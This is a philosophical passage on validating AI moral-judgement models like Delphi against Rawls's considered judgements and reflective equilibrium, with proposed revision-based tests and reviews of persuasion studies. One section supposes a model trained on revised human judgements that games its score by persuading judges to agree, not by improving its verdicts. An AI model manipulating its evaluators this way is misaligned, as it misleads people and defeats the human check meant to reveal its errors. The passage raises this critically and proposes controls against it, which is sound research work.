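The last condition is needed because a verdict that someone derived from a principle cannot be used to test that principle. Judges may still use common-sense rules, such as "people should keep their promises".

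A set of principles is an *explication* of these judgements if any competent person who applied it intelligently and consistently to the same cases would reach the same judgements. If the principles contradict even one considered judgement, or cannot settle the case it concerns, the explication is unsatisfactory. Rawls says that an explication is not a theory of what causes the judgements. It could therefore satisfy the prediction claim for competent judges without satisfying the explanation claim.

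An explication must also consist of principles, preferably few, that an average competent person can understand and apply. The kidney model's two weights nearly meet this requirement, since anyone can add up life-years and dependants. A neural network with billions of parameters is not an explication, however accurate.

Matching considered judgements is only one of four reasons Rawls gives for accepting a principle. The others are that competent judges come to accept it after open discussion, that it gives acceptable answers in difficult and new cases, and that judges keep it over some of their own judgements when the two conflict. As an example of the last, he says that people often blame others for traits they could not have changed even if they had chosen to. When someone points out the rule against such blame, they frequently decide that the rule is right and their judgement was mistaken.

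Two of the principles of justice that Rawls proposed apply to allocating a kidney. Under one, the strength of a claim to something depends on how much the claimant needs it. Under the other, when claims are equal and we cannot satisfy them all, we should choose by an impartial method such as drawing cards. So if patients A and B need the kidney equally, the hospital should draw cards. A respondent who chose B because B has a dependant would have to reconsider either that verdict or the principles.

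The kidney surveys do not meet Rawls's conditions. The patients are fictional, the choices are difficult and, in the controversial comparisons, people disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answers. Rawls would have excluded those comparisons, because he planned to find principles in clear cases and then see whether they settle the unclear ones. A developer could do something similar by fitting a model only to judgements that meet the conditions, then checking whether competent judges accept its output on contested cases after discussing them. A random split of the data would not test whether a model fitted to clear cases gives acceptable answers on contested ones.

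### Delphi's appeal to Rawls

Jiang and colleagues write that Rawls's procedure "foreshadowed" the framework behind Delphi. On their account, he imagined presenting many moral scenarios to various people and looking for patterns in their answers, but lacked the technology to do it. Rawls's text partly supports this reading, because he expected individual biases to cancel out across many people and cases. However, he wanted to ask only competent judges and to use only some of their judgements. The table compares his conditions with Delphi's training data, the Norm Bank.

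| Rawls's requirement | The Norm Bank |
|---|---|
| Competent judges | Jiang and colleagues did not choose the annotators |
| Nothing to fear or gain | Probably met, since annotators mostly judged strangers |
| Actual, ordinary conflicts | Partly met: many situations come from Reddit and an advice column, but crowdworkers invented others |
| Careful inquiry, with all sides heard | Not met: annotators read short descriptions, often one person's account |
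| Certainty | The labels do not record it |
| Agreement between judges | Met for ETHICS, which left out divisive questions, but unclear for the rest |
| No systematic use of principles | Unclear, though writing everyday rules of thumb is compatible with it |

These requirements would prevent some of Delphi's errors. For example, Rawls would not have asked people who know nothing about Indian table manners to judge them.

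Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that critics have questioned the competence of the judges in earlier studies of this type. They reply that people's philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups, and that bottom-up methods reliably describe patterns of moral judgement. This is a good defence of Delphi as a description. But Rawls wanted to describe competent judgement in order to find justifiable principles, so the comparison with him fits poorly with the team's insistence that Delphi is merely descriptive. Talat and colleagues make the related point that a psychologist who wanted to describe people's ethics would survey different populations, whereas Delphi's designers tried to extract general ethical principles from individual judgements.

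It is also doubtful that Delphi learned such principles. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave it standard morality questionnaires. Its answers were somewhat inconsistent but tended to reflect the moral principles associated with its annotators' demographic groups. Even perfectly consistent answers would have explicated only the judgements of the people who happened to label the data.

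### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Rawls revised his method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a considered judgement in the revised method is one that someone makes with the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. It can be about a particular case or a general principle. People reach *reflective equilibrium* by comparing their judgements with principles that might account for them and revising either side until the two agree.

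An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example relevant to allocating kidneys. Many people initially think that doctors should ignore a patient's age, just as they should ignore race. Then they notice that everyone ages, whereas people do not change race. A rule that treats the young and the old differently, and applies to everyone throughout their lives, does not create inequality between persons as a racial rule does. Some therefore conclude that rationing by age may sometimes be acceptable.

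Someone who adjusts only her judgements about cases and the principles that cover them reaches a *narrow* equilibrium. The entry compares this to working out the grammar behind a person's speech. Linguists who have identified the grammar do not ask whether she ought to have it, but we do ask whether someone ought to hold her moral principles, because different people can reach different narrow equilibria, such as a utilitarian one and a Kantian one.

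A *wide* equilibrium also includes rival moral theories, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from psychology, economics and other fields. In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, first published in 1979, Daniels (2010) argues against the view that a moral theory consists only of judgements and principles. He thinks that view makes justifying a theory intractable unless we give the judgements special authority. His alternative adds background theories, which must support the principles on partly independent grounds. Suppose someone defends giving kidneys to young patients with the theory that everyone deserves a fair share of life. The theory adds support if she also accepts it because of her views on pensions or dangerous jobs, but not if her only reason is that it favours young patients.

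A model fitted to people's existing judgements can describe at most a narrow equilibrium. Philosophers have also proposed *public* versions of the method, which use surveys or interviews. In one version, a philosopher adjusts her principles to the public's judgements about cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this adjustment is one-sided, because the people who supplied the judgements never get to revise them in light of the principles.

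### Turning the method into a test

Developers can let people revise their judgements by showing them where a model disagrees:

1. Ask people for their verdicts on a set of cases that the model has not seen.
2. Show them the cases where the model's verdict differs, with its reasons.
3. Record whether each person changes her verdict, changes a general principle or rejects the model's reason.
4. Score the model against the revised verdicts.

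The third step should also count against the model. The kidney model ranks patient C, who has three dependants, above patient A. Suppose a respondent reads the reason for this ranking and replies that having dependants matters but their number does not. If her verdict is unchanged, it is now better evidence of an error in the model than it was before, because she has considered the reason and rejected it.

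Developers should also keep hesitant answers. Rawls thought people could set aside judgements in which they had little confidence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person with far-right views who feels some hesitant attraction to equality. Excluding these hesitant judgements at the start would remove what might have corrected the person's other views.

Suppose a model agrees with a respondent on 80 of 100 two-option cases. She reconsiders the other 20 with the model's verdicts and reasons in view, and changes eight of her answers. The model now agrees with her on 88, but this increase alone does not show that it helped her correct eight mistakes.

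However, agreement could only have risen, because she reconsidered only the cases where they disagreed. Suppose noise alone would change 10 of her 100 answers if she answered everything again. If her answers are equally noisy both times, the model should still agree with about 80 of them, so about five changes must be towards the model and five away from it. Asking again about only the 20 disputed cases would include the five changes towards the model but not the five away from it. Agreement would therefore rise to about 85 even if she never saw the model's verdicts.

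That leaves three changes to explain. The model may have drawn her attention to something she had overlooked, or she may have assumed that its judgement was better than hers. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by randomly assigning similar respondents to see different things. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of 20 verdicts might change to match what respondents see. Respondents in the first row see no verdict, so that row counts changes towards the model's verdict.

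| What respondents see | If good reasons correct mistakes | If people defer to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed cases only | 5 | 5 |
| Disputed cases with the model's verdicts and reasons | 8 | 8 |
| Disputed cases with the model's verdicts but no reasons | 5 | 8 |
| Disputed cases with the reasons, without saying that they come from a model | 8 | 5 |
| Cases where they agreed with the model, with the opposite verdicts and reasons for them, presented as the model's | 1 | 4 |

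The second row is the original experiment, where correction and deference look the same. The last row is the most informative, because it tests whether people can resist a bad suggestion. The baseline there is about one change in 20 cases, since five noisy changes are spread over 80 agreed cases. Researchers would have to tell participants about the deception afterwards.

### What happens when people reconsider

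Recent experiments give some idea of how much people revise their moral judgements without seeing a model's opinion. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports two exploratory studies, with 148 and 451 participants, and a confirmatory one with 1,313. In the confirmatory study, each participant used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. The inconsistency score was the sum of the differences between the two ratings in each pair, so it could range from 0 to 25.

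Participants then judged the cases again in one of three ways. One group saw them one at a time, as before. Another saw both cases in a pair on one screen. The third also saw their own first answers and had to say whether those answers were consistent.

| Second round | Average reduction in inconsistency | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|---|
| One case at a time | 23% | 38% |
| Both cases together | 38% | 52% |
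| Both together, with a question about consistency | 48% | 51% |

Seeing the cases together helped significantly more than seeing them one at a time. The extra benefit of the explicit question was not statistically significant. Some people recognised that their answers were inconsistent and left them that way, while others became more consistent without acknowledging a problem.

Noise alone would not explain the overall improvement, because the score covered all five pairs, not just those that had been inconsistent. The result supports using revised judgements in validation. A control group is also necessary, because inconsistency fell by 23% when participants simply answered the same questions again.

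But more consistent judgements are not necessarily more accurate. Someone who rates one act 2 and an equivalent act 5 can become consistent by settling on either number, and only one may be right. The researchers also had to decide which cases were equivalent. And showing two cases together draws attention to whatever differs between them, as in the preference reversals that Landy and colleagues found, so it is not a neutral way of helping people reflect.

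### Ratings and persuasion

Asking people to rate a model's moral answers is easier than having them revise their own. Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*, had 299 American adults compare moral evaluations written by people with ones written by GPT-4. Without knowing where the answers came from, participants rated GPT-4's as better on almost every dimension, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When the researchers then asked them to identify the computer's answers, participants did better than chance.

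*AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

These results are striking for models that are no longer current, but ratings are a weaker test than whether people revise their judgements. A participant can call an answer thoughtful without accepting its verdict, and she may never have formed a view to compare it with. She may also be rewarding clear prose or a kind tone, as Kilov and colleagues' raters may have done. A high average rating does not show which judgements, if any, the answers would lead people to change.

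A model can persuade people to revise their judgements to match its own, which raises its score when developers test it against those revised judgements. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The study did not test whether people's moral judgements improved, but its results make it unsafe to assume that only good reasons persuade people.

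Suppose a model produces equally persuasive arguments for any verdict. In the table of invented results, people might make eight changes when they see its reasons without knowing the source, which would look like correction. Hiding the source prevents people from deferring to the model, but skilful arguments can still sway them. Only the last row would reveal the problem, by showing that people also accept the model's reasons for the reversed verdicts.

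Developers can make this problem worse by training the model on its score against revised judgements. Training would then reward the model for changing the judges' minds as well as for predicting their judgements. If the model became persuasive enough, its score could in principle rise from 80 to 100 without any change in its own verdicts. This is another case of overoptimisation, but here the optimisation alters the human judgements that were supposed to reveal it.

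Several controls would help. Researchers can show each of the model's arguments beside the best available argument for the opposite verdict, written at the same length and in a similar style. They can ask again a few weeks later, since a well-turned phrase may lose its effect faster than a fact that someone had overlooked. They can also give participants new cases without any input from the model. A person who has accepted that the number of dependants matters should apply this to patients she has never discussed, but someone who merely went along with a verdict may not. Developers should also keep a group of judges whom the model has never tried to convince. Those judges can read facts and arguments chosen by people, and developers should not train the model on their revised verdicts.

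### Can a coherent prejudice pass?

Even with these controls, people may reflect honestly and end up with a consistent set of bad judgements. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued that making beliefs coherent cannot justify them if there was no reason to believe them in the first place. For example, a landlord who turns away Roma tenants might notice that he would not want anyone to treat him like that. He could restore coherence by giving up his prejudice, but he could also do it by deciding that owners may choose their tenants however they like.

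Defenders reply that this objection is strongest against narrow equilibrium. In wide equilibrium, the landlord must also consider evidence about Roma tenants, the origins of his attitude and the arguments against discrimination. That makes it harder for him to keep his prejudice, but not impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that someone with an unshakeable commitment to killing at random could still hold that commitment in equilibrium, and compares this person to a creationist who follows scientific procedure and reaches unreasonable findings. T. M. Scanlon points out that we can agree that someone has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without agreeing that their conclusions are justified. His point is a sensible defence of the method, but it means that a model could agree with judgements in equilibrium and still give wrong verdicts.

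Defenders also reply that Brandt's own method has the same weakness. He wanted to base moral principles on desires that have survived criticism by facts and logic, without relying on moral judgements. But the society that gave the landlord his prejudices also shaped his desires, and facts and logic may not remove that influence. This reply doesn't show that our starting judgements deserve any trust. Like Huemer, defenders still have to explain why such judgements are reliable. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes that they have no causal account of this, though they can answer that nobody has one for mathematics or logic either.

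Peter Singer objects to the judgements because of where they come from. Most people are more reluctant to push someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley than to divert the trolley so that it kills someone. Singer argues that this greater reluctance is an emotional response that evolved when people could kill only at close range, and that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. He concludes that judgements like these should not be central to moral theory. A defender of wide equilibrium can treat his argument as one of the background theories and revise her judgements if it convinces her.

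Singer replies that a method which can absorb every criticism is "close to vacuous". Scanlon accepts much of this but says that under the method nobody may declare a class of judgements justified, or exclude one, before the process begins. This objection is less troubling for validation than for philosophy, because anyone who runs the test has to choose particular facts, arguments and cases, and an order to present them in.

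Those choices can affect the result. Rawls accepted that the course of reflection may influence where a person ends up, and that even one person may have no unique equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which professional philosophers' judgements about cases depended on order and wording, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Researchers should therefore show the model's disagreements to different groups in different orders. If the groups settle on different verdicts, the researchers should score the model against each group's verdicts separately, because there is no single set of revised judgements to use.

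Singer also accused Rawls of subjectivism and relativism. O'Neil answers in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* that Rawls's procedure relies only on judgements that competent judges share. O'Neil argues that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles, and that everyone eventually has to appeal to some moral consensus.

This answer depends on who counts as a competent judge. In the slaveholding society, 95% of free citizens approve of slavery, but Rawls's conditions would exclude many of their judgements. Owners stand to gain from their verdict, and nobody has given enslaved people a fair chance to state their side. A competent judge would also have to imagine being enslaved and give that person's interests the same care as their own. The conditions therefore give stronger grounds for rejecting the slaveholders' model than any consistency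 test can, even though none of them mentions slavery. A slaveholder could still object that he owes enslaved people no such care. Rawls includes it among the habits that people believe are necessary for fair decisions, but that is a moral belief, and the slaveholder rejects it.
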